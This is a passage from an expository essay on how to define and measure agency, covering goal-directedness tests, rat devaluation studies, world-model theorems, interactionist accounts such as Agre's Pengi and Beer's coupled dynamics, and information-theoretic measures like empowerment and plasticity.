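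This case also shows how hard it can be to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues call the method theoretical rather than practical, and object that Kenton's group never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same mouse can be described with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. Both objections are fair, but neither affects the idea of testing a system by changing what its actions lead to.

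### Rats and wasps

Psychologists ran tests of this kind on animals long before mechanism nodes were introduced. One such test, outcome devaluation, distinguishes goal-directed control from habit. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned kind and others ill after eating the free kind, until the rats avoided that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no food.

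The rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed less than the rats that had learned to avoid the free ones. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. The test delivered no pellets, so the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

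Adams found in 1982 that practice could remove this sensitivity. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as often as rats whose food had not been devalued. The extra training apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. Someone who only watched the rats press for food would have had no reason to suspect this, since a habit can also produce frequent pressing.

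Devaluation tests only part of sensitivity to consequences, because it changes how good the food is but not the link between lever and food. The equivalent for the mouse would be spoiling the cheese. Changing the ice would instead test whether the mouse adapts when the same action leads to a different place.

A story about a digger wasp shows how such tests can mislead. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, leaves it there while inspecting the inside, and then comes out to pull it in. In 1879, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a short distance away during the inspection. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and the same thing happened some forty times. Dennett and others used the story as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

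Fred Keijzer traced the history of the Sphex anecdote in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that the evidence had always been ambiguous. These wasps don't usually repeat the inspection endlessly. Fabre himself found some that soon stopped and dragged the cricket straight in, but the popular version leaves them out. Even the wasps that kept inspecting the burrow weren't clearly making a mistake, since something might have entered it while they were fetching the cricket. A better test would make the inspection useless or harmful and give the wasp a chance to learn this.

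### What adaptable agents have to know

The rats with little training seem to have known what the lever did. This raises the question of whether every adaptable agent needs such knowledge, which researchers often call a *world model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as still ambiguous, since it covers everything from video generators to learned simulators. In the theorems below, a world model is a sufficiently accurate account of how the environment works, including, for example, the probability that an action leads to a particular result.

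Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem about agents that can cope with changes in their environment. The following example shows the idea. A doctor has to say whether each patient on a ward is infected, without examining them, and scores a point for each correct answer. The best policy is to say "infected" whenever more than half of the patients are. An observer asks what the doctor would say if somebody deliberately infected a known fraction of the patients, chosen at random. If the doctor would switch from "healthy" to "infected" when the fraction reaches 3/8, the natural infection rate must be 20%, because

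3/8 + 5/8 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The observer then asks the same question about a ward where everyone has had a vaccine. If the doctor would now switch at 4/9, the natural rate must be 10%, since 4/9 + 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.5. The observer has learned from the doctor's decisions alone that the vaccine halves infections. The proof generalizes this method by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches.

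The theorem assumes that the task involves a single decision, and that this decision can't affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff, just as a diagnosis doesn't affect whether the patient is infected. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other tasks but do not prove it. The theorem also requires the best decision to depend on the environment. Most importantly, the agent must do well after every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent knows which change has happened but cannot practise in the changed environment.

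If the agent is optimal under all these changes, one can recover the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff, except in a few finely balanced environments. If its regret is small, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

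Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent's policy doesn't involve chance. It can pursue any goal consisting of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

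√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.75 when *n* = 2, which is too large to be useful. It falls to about 0.075 when *n* = 101 and 0.0075 when *n* = 10,001. An agent that can manage longer plans must therefore have more accurate information about its environment.

The proof again relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot must either turn left and then open it at most *r* times in ten pushes, or turn right and then open it more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, an optimal robot turns right, because the door has about a 62% chance of opening more than twice. When *r* is 3, it turns left, because the door has about a 65% chance of opening at most three times. The switch at 3 shows that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten.

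Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be achieved in the next step, even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals concern the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

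Richens and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of it. The challenge only partly succeeds. As they acknowledge, their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history. Brooks could therefore accept that a general agent's behaviour carries this information and still deny that the agent contains an explicit model.

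The theorems also apply only to very adaptable agents. Mr Jones responds to a new kind of grass, but he may be helpless if his soil turns acidic, and a bacterium responds to even fewer changes. Richens and Everitt expect such agents to have some causal knowledge, but not a complete model. Some evidence suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, a version of their procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. But the environment was small and fully visible, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents in the real world.

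### Noise and steadfastness

A more responsive system is not always more of an agent, even among simple systems. Consider a toy car that turns left when its radio crackles and right when it is silent. If crackling and silence are equally likely, each observation carries 1 bit of information about the next action, the maximum for two possible actions. A mouse that has learned where the cheese usually is goes right every time, so what it sees from moment to moment carries no information about its actions. The car therefore has more plasticity, which is the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions. But the mouse will go left if the cheese moves, whereas the car will follow its radio whatever the consequences.

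Randomness is not in itself the problem. Cifuentes describes two places that look identical but require different actions to reach the goal. An agent without memory that always does the same thing in the same surroundings never reaches the goal, while one that picks its actions at random eventually does. One could test whether the random agent is sensitive to consequences by making the two places look different, giving it time to learn, and seeing whether it stops acting at random.

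A good agent must also be able to leave its behaviour unchanged when a change in the world gives it no reason to act differently. A surgeon who ignores a ringing telephone during an operation is less sensitive to noise than one who looks up at every sound, but is no less of an agent, as long as they would respond to a fire alarm. Similarly, the mouse should keep going right if its chance of landing where it chose rises from 0.75 to 0.95, since right is still the better choice. Kenton and colleagues build this into their method by assuming that an agent never switches between equally good decision rules without a motive.

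A fairer measure separately counts responses to changes that call for different behaviour and responses to changes that don't. The invented figures below describe four systems, each facing ten changes of each kind.

| System | Changed when it should | Changed when it shouldn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast surgeon | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.9 |
| Jumpy surgeon | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.4 |
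| Toy car with a radio | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Player piano | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The jumpy surgeon changes most often, 16 times, and even the car changes more often than the steadfast surgeon. The difference between the two rates gives a much more sensible order. It also gives the car and the piano the same score, which seems right, because neither responds to the results of its behaviour.

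This measure requires a stated goal, because a ringing telephone is a distraction for a surgeon but not for a receptionist. The need for a goal makes responsiveness more like competence, but either is still possible without the other. If Mr Jones buys grass that needs half as much water and gives it so little that it dies, he has responded to the change incompetently. The rock in the pipe succeeds without responding to anything. Responsiveness and competence coincide only when an agent has to do well after every possible change, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, where low regret requires both.

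The most difficult case is an agent whose best action never changes. A witness who refuses to lie may turn down every bribe, but a recording of the same testimony would also stay the same whatever anyone offered. Behavioural tests can't distinguish them unless some change makes lying the better choice. Kenton and colleagues can't identify a decision without such a change, and Richens and Everitt exclude tasks where the best decision is always the same. Fischer and Ravizza's distinction helps because the witness can recognise a bribe as a reason to lie and judge that it isn't good enough, while the recording can't recognise anything. Fischer and Ravizza would require only that the process behind the refusal also be able to respond to some reason that is good enough, such as the chance to save a life by lying.

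## The interactionist view of agency

An experimenter has to change the ice or move the cheese to find out whether a mouse is sensitive to consequences. A competence rating also means little unless the environments it covers are specified. Interactionists interpret these facts to mean that the mouse and its surroundings jointly produce what the mouse does, and some conclude that its agency is joint too. Another possible interpretation is that agency lies wholly in the mouse and the surroundings only reveal it.

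### Mentalism and interactionism

Philip Agre, in *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), contrasts two ways of thinking about people. *Mentalism* treats the mind as a container where perceptions go in, behaviour comes out, and the contents differ in kind from everything outside. Agre's *interactionism* starts from a person's involvement in a world of familiar activities.

In the chapter *Machinery and dynamics*, Agre counts behaviourism as a form of mentalism because behaviourists drew a boundary that stimuli cross in one direction and responses in the other, although they avoided talking about the mind's contents. By that standard, the reinforcement learning loop of observations and actions is mentalist too.

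Agre argues mainly against the "planning view" of human activity. In 1960, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that people organise what they do by executing Plans, hierarchies of steps that work essentially like computer programs. On this view, breakfast goes smoothly because the person making it follows an internal representation of making breakfast. Agre instead attributes the orderliness of activity to people's interactions with their worlds. The bread is where it was yesterday, the toaster pops up when the toast is done, and the person keeps deciding what to do next. One breakfast resembles another because the person's relationship with the kitchen is stable.

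Agre accepts that people make plans, but he regards a plan as one resource among many for deciding what to do now. A cook may follow a recipe that calls for frying onions until they are soft, but must still decide when to stir them. Agre borrows an idea from the philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain why the planning view seems natural. People notice problems and overlook routine, so they come to think of life as a series of problems that need thought. Agre admits that this explanation is hard to evaluate and may be a just-so story. Even if it is true, planning could still matter a great deal, since a few rare problems may have the largest consequences.

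### A program that plays without a plan

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo. Agre and Chapman designed it to show that complex, apparently planned activity doesn't require explicit models of the world. Agre credits Chapman as the main programmer. In Pengo, as Lee Spector describes it in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block can crush a bee or the penguin.

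Pengi chooses each move from the current state of the game, whereas a conventional program would record the position of every block and bee, then search for a good sequence of moves. Pengi picks out objects by their role in what it is doing, such as "the block I'm about to kick" or "the bee that is chasing me", rather than by a permanent label for each one. Agre calls this *deictic representation*. It allows one rule for running away to work for every bee. Each step the penguin takes can depend only on where things are at that moment, even when it seems to be following a plan of several steps, as when it walks round a block and kicks it at a bee.

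The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg objected to a related kind of system and extended his criticism to Pengi. He argued that a machine that stores a response to every possible situation soon becomes too large to build. Forty yes-or-no facts about a maze allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. Chapman's basic answer, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, was that most of the maze doesn't matter at any one time. If the decision to run away depends on three yes-or-no facts about the nearest bee, there are only eight cases to cover, however many blocks the maze contains.

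Pengi is good evidence that organised activity doesn't always require a plan. It is weaker evidence about everyday human life, because the game shows the player everything that matters and the program's designers had already worked out which facts to look for.

### Two interactionist claims

*Explanatory interactionism* is the claim that the best way to explain behaviour is to study agent and environment together. *Constitutive interactionism* is the stronger claim that agency is itself a property of the interaction between them.

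Pengi supports only the explanatory claim, and much interactionist research needs no more than that. *Computational Research on Interaction and Agency* (Agre, 1995) describes the shared aim of such projects as using accounts of interaction to analyse living agents and design artificial ones. Randall Beer, who builds and analyses simple artificial agents, says in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* that the proper unit for analysing the mechanisms of behaviour is the whole brain-body-environment system. Both statements are about method. They are compatible with agency belonging to the agent, just as a key's shape belongs to the key even though explaining why it opens a door requires looking at the lock.

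The opposing view defines an agent by what is inside it. *Agent*, a web page setting out one group's approach to research on dangerous AI, lists a boundary, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism that uses the model and values to choose actions. The page argues for including the world model. Suppose a system would reliably push the world towards certain outcomes in many different environments. Actions that help in one environment can do harm in another, so the system must use what it observes to work out which environment it is in, and this requires some kind of model.

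The last step is the doubtful one because, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues showed, a policy can carry information about the world without containing a separate model that it uses. *Agent* partly allows for this, since it doesn't require the parts to be sharply separate and says that systems can have this structure to some degree. But if a world model can be thoroughly mixed up with the rest of the system, finding one tells us less about how the system works.

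Both sides identify agents partly by what they would do in different environments, but disagree about whether that fact belongs to the agent or to something larger.

### Beer's coupled equations

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, expresses the explanatory claim mathematically. A *dynamical system* is a set of changing quantities together with a rule for how they change. Beer treats the agent and its environment as two such systems:

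*x*ₐ′ = A(*x*ₐ; S(*x*ₑ))

*x*ₑ′ = E(*x*ₑ; M(*x*ₐ))

Here *x*ₐ is the agent's state, *x*ₑ is the environment's state, and the prime means "rate of change". The rules A and E determine how each system changes. S represents the environment's effects on the agent, including those on its senses, and M represents the agent's effects on the environment, including its movements. If S had no effect, the agent would resemble the sealed clock, and if M had none, the agent could observe the environment but not affect it. When both have effects, each system influences how the other changes, which is called *coupling*.

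Together the two equations describe one larger system, which can behave in ways that neither part would alone. Beer concludes that agent and environment are in general jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. He describes an agent's fit with its environment as a condition that the larger system has to satisfy over time. For an animal, the condition might be staying alive.

*The dynamics of perception and action* applies a similar approach to human tasks, including bouncing a ball on a racquet. Suppose a player moves the racquet up and down in a steady rhythm and hits the ball while the racquet is rising but slowing down. A ball that bounces too high comes down late, meets a slower racquet and bounces lower the next time. The error shrinks although the player hasn't corrected it. Someone who studied only the player's brain would miss this, and might attribute to the player a correction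 that came from the motion of the ball and racquet.

But Beer's equations also apply to things that aren't agents, such as two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam and can affect each other's swing. Coupling is therefore not enough for agency, and measuring the influence in each direction would not by itself provide the missing condition. Wheeler, in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, argues that we should think of cognition in terms of dynamical systems, but only certain classes of them, namely those that control the activity of sufficiently complex agents with bodies.

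### Walking with and without feedback

Beer tested his approach on a simulated body with one leg. A network of five artificial neurons controlled the leg, and a sensor could send the network the leg's angle. Beer found good networks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best performers with random changes. He evolved some networks with the sensor always available, some without it, and some with it available only part of the time.

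| Sensor during evolution | Walking with the sensor | Walking without the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | good | usually poor |
| Never available | not applicable | good |
| Sometimes available | good | good, but less so |

A network that evolved with constant feedback could rely on the leg to produce the rhythm. As the leg swung back with its foot on the ground, the sensor's reading changed. This change made the network lift the foot and swing the leg forward, which changed the reading again. Without those changes, the network tended to settle into a constant state and the leg stopped. The network and body therefore produced the walking rhythm together, and someone who examined the disconnected network would not have found it.

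A network that evolved without the sensor had to generate its own rhythm. It still needed a leg and ground to walk, but it had no feedback from the leg with which to time its steps, so it could not have adjusted if the leg had grown longer. The experiment therefore supports explanatory interactionism without showing that every behaviour depends equally on feedback. Researchers must determine case by case how much of a rhythm comes from the controller. In stick insects, for example, some nerve cells can produce rhythmic activity without signals from the legs when stimulated with a drug, but the pattern only partly resembles that of normal walking.

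### One thermostat in three rooms

A thermostat is simple enough to calculate how much its results depend on its surroundings. Unlike the earlier thermostat, which could only turn a boiler on or off, this one can heat or cool by any amount. It measures the room's temperature *T* and sends out a signal *g*(20 − *T*), where *g* is how strongly it reacts to being a degree away from 20. If the temperature outside is 0 degrees, the room's temperature changes at the rate

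*T*′ = −*aT* + *hg*(20 − *T*).

The first term is the heat escaping, so a draughty room has a larger *a*. The number *h* is the effect of the thermostat's signal on the room. It is negative if the equipment is wired backwards, so that a signal for heat produces cold. The thermostat has *g* = 9 throughout, and time is in hours.

The temperature stops changing when the two terms cancel out, which happens at

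*T* = 20*hg* / (*a* + *hg*).

| Room | *a* | *h* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well insulated | 1 | 1 | settles at 18 degrees |
| Draughty | 9 | 1 | settles at 10 degrees |
| Wired backwards | 1 | −1 | runs away |

In the insulated room, heating and loss balance at 18 degrees, where the room loses 18 degrees an hour and the thermostat supplies 9 × (20 − 18) = 18. If the room starts at another temperature, the gap between its temperature and 18 degrees halves about every four minutes. In the draughty room, heating and loss balance only at 10 degrees, where both equal 90 degrees an hour.

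In the room with the wiring reversed, the equation becomes *T*′ = 8*T* − 180. The two terms balance at 22.5 degrees, but any departure from that temperature grows. A room that starts at 18 degrees cools at first by 36 degrees an hour. As it gets colder, the thermostat calls for more heat, which the reversed wiring turns into more cooling, and after a quarter of an hour the temperature is about −11. Real equipment would soon reach its limits, but until then the thermostat makes the room colder by following its usual rule.

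The same device is fairly competent in one room, poor in the next and harmful in the third. The temperature depends on the ratio of *a* to *hg*, so the contributions of room and thermostat don't simply add together, and it makes little sense to ask what share of the 18 degrees comes from the thermostat. Making the room nine times draughtier and the thermostat nine times more sensitive (*g* = 81) would produce 18 degrees again.

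### Flocks, bacteria and oil droplets

Other agents can also be part of the environment. *Interactive agential dynamics* (Brancazio, 2023) takes examples from *active matter*, collections of things that each use energy to move themselves, such as a flock of starlings or a suspension of microscopic particles propelled by chemical reactions. Brancazio argues that researchers have been too quick to explain group behavior by attributing complex mental abilities to the group's members.

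In the Vicsek model, which physicists use to study flocks, each particle repeatedly turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. For example, three neighbours with headings of 10, 30 and 50 degrees would all turn to 30. This rule can produce flocking without a leader, a memory or a plan. Researchers can add *noise*, random errors that make alignment harder. At a certain level of noise, the flock breaks up and the particles move randomly.

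Surroundings also affect how groups move. Brancazio describes experiments by Thutupalli and colleagues with self-propelled oil droplets. Between closely spaced walls, the droplets briefly formed bands and then scattered. When the walls were farther apart, the bands were stable and could pass through bands travelling the other way and re-form. Similarly, dense, well-fed groups of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* swim in turbulent patterns, while starving, less dense groups form bands around the edge of a dish.

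Brancazio concludes that researchers should study interactions in their own right, because researchers can change an interaction and see what happens. This challenges *methodological individualism*, the practice of explaining behaviour through the properties of individuals. An individualist can correctly reply that the flock follows from the rule each Vicsek particle carries, together with the particles' positions and the noise. But a single particle has nothing to align with, so researchers still have to put the particles together to learn what the rules will produce.

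The argument gives little support to the constitutive claim, and Brancazio doesn't offer it as support. To study interactions, Brancazio counts anything that uses its own energy to act as an agent, including an oil droplet. Brancazio also says that defining what makes something an agent requires claims about an individual, and that we can treat interactions as objects of study without committing to their existence in a "metaphysically robust sense".

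### From joint dependence to joint agency

The thermostat makes the constitutive claim tempting. If competence changes whenever the room does, it seems arbitrary to credit the thermostat alone. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The dimensions of agency describe a system's behaviour over time.
2. That behaviour depends jointly on the system and its environment.
3. Agency therefore belongs to the pair.

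The examples above support the second premise well. Even the walker with a rhythm of its own can't walk without the ground. But the conclusion follows from the two premises only if we also assume that whenever something depends on two things, it belongs to both of them together.

Solubility is a counterexample to that assumption. Salt shows its solubility only in water, and the dissolving depends on both substances, but a dry crystal is already soluble. Philosophers call such a property a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Agency may also be a disposition, like skill at chess, which a champion still has while asleep.

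The thermostat fits this reply better than it first seems to. With *g* = 9, the room settles at 180*h* / (*a* + 9*h*) degrees whenever *h* is positive. The temperature varies from room to room, but the formula that covers all the rooms depends on the numbers 9 and 20, which are properties of the thermostat. This casts doubt on the first premise, because ratings for competence and responsiveness cover what a system would do in many situations, not only what happens in one place. A system can have that wider pattern by itself, even while it is still in its box.

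Interactionists can answer that solubility depends on water more than the example suggests. About 36 grams of salt dissolve in 100 millilitres of water at room temperature, and almost none dissolves in cooking oil. "Soluble" is usually short for "soluble in water", which works because everybody assumes the same liquid. People comparing agents have no such standard environment to assume, as the dispute over reference machines showed. This answer is right about the ratings, but it doesn't show that the property belongs to the pair, because the salt is still what is soluble in water.

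They can also point out that agents, unlike salt, become what they are by interacting. Kelso (2016), in *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency*, analyses experiments in which a baby's movements change something in the world, as when a ribbon ties its foot to a mobile. The baby first moves spontaneously, and the visible effect leads it to move more. Kelso argues that this feedback produces a sudden change in which the baby discovers that it can make things happen. If he is right, agency begins in interaction. But a property that arises through interaction can still belong to one thing alone, as when a needle stroked with a magnet stays magnetic after the magnet is gone.

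### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make a related charge against the theory of the *extended mind*, which holds that a notebook or a calculator can be part of somebody's mind. They argue that its defenders often conclude that an object is part of the mind because the two are closely coupled, and they call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. One of their examples is the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. The strip and the room affect each other continually, but nobody concludes that the bending extends into the room.

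The charge seems fair when the constitutive argument relies on coupling alone. But interactionists can reasonably reply that the strip's bending is the wrong comparison for agency. Keeping a room at 18 degrees is also a process, and the room has to be part of it. If agency is more like keeping the room warm than like bending, then counting the environment as part of agency is not a fallacy.

The dispute therefore depends on whether "agency" means an achievement, as it partly does in the LessWrong definition, or a capacity, as in Chai and Railton's. If it is an achievement, the constitutive claim is plausible, but it awkwardly implies that a fox loses agency when the rabbits leave the wood. If it is a capacity, Adams and Aizawa's objection holds. "Capacity" fits the proposed dimensions better, since most of them concern what a system is able or inclined to do.

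Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose work Brancazio discusses, give a different answer. They hold that a social interaction can itself be an autonomous process, which the participants keep going and which affects what they do. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the left, then both to the right, and go on blocking each other although each wants to get past. The relation between these people and their encounter is stronger than the one between the strip and the room. But De Jaegher and Di Paolo also hold that an interaction is social only if the participants remain autonomous, so their theory doesn't move the agents' own autonomy into the interaction.

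### A loop through agent and world

A more direct constitutive theory has to explain why a bacterium in its pond is an agent and two clocks on a beam are not. *A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment* (2026), a forum post by an independent researcher, offers one explanation. It first requires a definition of agency to cover RNA, bacteria, humans and corporations, and rejects any concept that does not apply to all of them. For example, reward does not apply to RNA, nor representation to the simplest agents.

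According to the post, what remains is a causal loop that runs through the agent and part of its environment. Each side must remain partly unpredictable from the other, though each also carries some information about the other. The loop must also depend on its own activity to continue. A bacterium plausibly meets this last condition, because it swims towards nutrients and uses their energy to keep swimming. The two clocks don't, because their swinging doesn't wind them.

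The last condition improves on coupling alone, but the method of reaching it is open to question. Someone who doubts that RNA is an agent has no reason to reject representation as a condition of agency because RNA lacks it. The uncertainty requirement also seems to have the odd implication that a prisoner who could perfectly predict everything in a cell would no longer be an agent there, even while deciding how to spend the afternoon.

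This account also falls short of establishing the constitutive claim. The post says that agency requires the loop, and that the loop runs through "the agent and a portion of its environment", which already treats the agent as one part of the loop. A fish also requires water, but the surrounding water is not part of the fish. To establish the constitutive claim, the account would have to show that agency consists in the loop, and that the part inside the skin or casing has no agency of its own. It would also need a way to decide how much of the environment the loop includes, which is a question about where to draw an agent's boundary.

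### Planning about absent things

Interaction seems least important when people think about things that aren't there. Someone with closed eyes can plan next summer's beach holiday, compare two routes and decide against both. The beach can't guide these thoughts the way a bee on the screen guides Pengi. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call such problems "representation-hungry", because solving them seems to require something inside the person that stands in for what is absent.

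One interactionist strategy is to look for memory outside the head. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) argue that a description of an environment should include the conventions that agents maintain in it, and they call this richer environment a *lifeworld*. Their example is Toast, a program that acts as a short-order breakfast cook. It can decide what to do next with a very simple mechanism, partly because the positions and states of objects can record its progress. A cook frying six eggs would need six bits of memory, one for each egg, to remember which ones still need turning. If the cook moves each egg to the left side of the pan after turning it, the cook can see which ones are left to turn by glancing at the pan.

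Diaries, shopping lists and maps work in much the same way, so people rely on internal memory less than it might seem. But this strategy works only while the objects are within reach. The cook has to remember the eggs if somebody covers the pan, and also has to remember what the left side means. The strategy is even harder to apply to things that have never existed, such as a bridge an engineer is only beginning to imagine.

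Interactionists can add that the engineer has seen other bridges, so the coupling still exists but extends over years. That is true, but something has to preserve the effects of those earlier encounters, and the obvious candidate is the engineer's brain. Counting any past contact with the world as coupling would also make explanatory interactionism trivial, since everything a person knows comes from some such contact.

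Agre's view of plans gives the explanatory claim a better defence. If plans are resources, interactionists can accept that people represent absent things, and ask how people use these representations when they act. Interactionists can also study what happens inside the agent. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, Beer studied a simulated agent evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. He analysed the whole coupled system, then the interaction between agent and environment, and then the neurons that made the agent's behaviour possible.

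The constitutive claim is harder to defend in the case of the person in the armchair, who seems to exercise agency while barely interacting with the room. An interactionist might answer that planning counts as agency only because the planner could later act on the plan. But then agency depends on what the person would do in surroundings that may never exist, just as the solubility of dry salt depends on what would happen in water.

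## Measuring influence in both directions

Beer's equations for a coupled agent and environment have one term for each direction of influence, but no common unit for comparing the two. With information theory, both can be measured in bits. *Empowerment* is the most that an agent's actions can influence its later observations, and *plasticity* is how much its observations influence its later actions. Both measures describe the coupling between agent and environment, so an interactionist looking for a measure of agency might well start with them.

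### Empowerment with and without feedback

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel into which an agent sends a sequence of *n* actions and from which it then receives an observation. The *capacity* of a channel is the highest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. Their definition is

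empowerment = max I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *O*ₙ),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for the sequence of actions.

If chance plays no part, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose a mouse in a long corridor can step left, step right or stay where it is, and can see which square it is on. Two moves can take it to any of five squares, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. At the end of the corridor it can reach only three squares, so its two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits. Chance also lowers empowerment. If a boiler does the opposite of its thermostat's on/off command one time in ten, the thermostat's one-step empowerment is 0.53 bits.

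An agent's empowerment depends on its sensors as well as its actions. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is. Moving the box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment, because empowerment only counts effects that the agent can sense.

Empowerment measures an agent's potential influence because it is a maximum over possible distributions of actions. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, the agent need not follow the distribution that achieves this maximum, so a mouse that never moves has the same empowerment as one that runs about. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an embodied agent and its environment.

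Klyubin's agents are *open-loop*, meaning that they choose the whole sequence of actions before seeing any results. Some recent work, such as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), still uses this form. But most agents observe their surroundings as they act. In *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Capdepuy (2010) added feedback, so that each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far.

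Feedback creates a problem for the formula, because mutual information has no direction. If a man puts up his umbrella whenever it starts to rain, the umbrella and the rain have a lot of mutual information, even though the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This can't happen with an open-loop agent, because its actions never depend on its observations. Capdepuy therefore replaced mutual information with a quantity that has a direction.

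### Directed information

That quantity is *directed information*, which James Massey defined in 1990. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag et al., 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko's work on two-way communication in the 1960s. Marko applied his theory to a pair of monkeys. In the pattern he called "dictator", one monkey has more influence on the other and is also harder to predict, even for an observer who knows what both have done so far.

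The directed information from actions to observations is

I(*A* → *O*) = I(*A*₁; *O*₁) + I(*A*₁, *A*₂; *O*₂ | *O*₁) + … + I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *O*ₙ | *O*₁, …, *O*ₙ₋₁).

Each term is the amount by which the actions so far help to predict the latest observation, for someone who already knows all the earlier observations. In the other direction, each action comes before the observation with the same number, so only earlier observations count:

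I(*O* → *A*) = I(*O*₁; *A*₂ | *A*₁) + … + I(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ₋₁; *A*ₙ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ₋₁).

Someone who knows it has been raining learns nothing more about the next minute's weather from seeing the umbrella, so the directed information from umbrella to rain is zero. The directed information from rain to umbrella is positive.

The influences in the two directions add up to the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of observations. This is Massey's *conservation law*. All the information the two sequences share therefore consists of an outward part and an inward part.

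Directed information can still be positive when one series predicts another without influencing it. Tsur and colleagues consider a series of fair coin tosses and a second series that always shows the next toss. For *n* tosses, the directed information from the second series to the first is *n* − 1 bits, and in the other direction it is zero. The same data could come from a machine that sets each outcome to match the second series, or from a clairvoyant who writes down each toss in advance and has no effect on the coin. In the formal loop of agent and environment, every action and observation depends only on the history and on chance, which rules out clairvoyance. Tsur and colleagues show that in such a setting, the probabilities in the formula are the ones an experimenter would find by setting the actions from outside. In recordings of real animals or machines, a hidden common cause can still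 look like influence.

### Plasticity and its mirror

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. If the agent might face any of several environments, its plasticity is the highest value across them.

They also wanted to measure plasticity over any part of an agent's life, whereas Massey's formula requires two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning. Their *generalised directed information* allows any two windows of time. Write *O*(*a*:*b*) for the observations from step *a* to step *b*. The plasticity from those observations to the actions from step *c* to step *d* is the sum of

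I(*O*(*a*:*m*); *A*ᵢ | *O*(1:*a*−1), *A*(1:*i*−1))

over every action *A*ᵢ in the second window that comes after the first observation in the first. Here *m* is the smaller of *b* and *i* − 1, so that no observation counts as an influence on an earlier action. The formula also takes as known whatever the agent observed before the first window opened. Otherwise one early event that caused both a later observation and a later action would make the first seem to influence the second.

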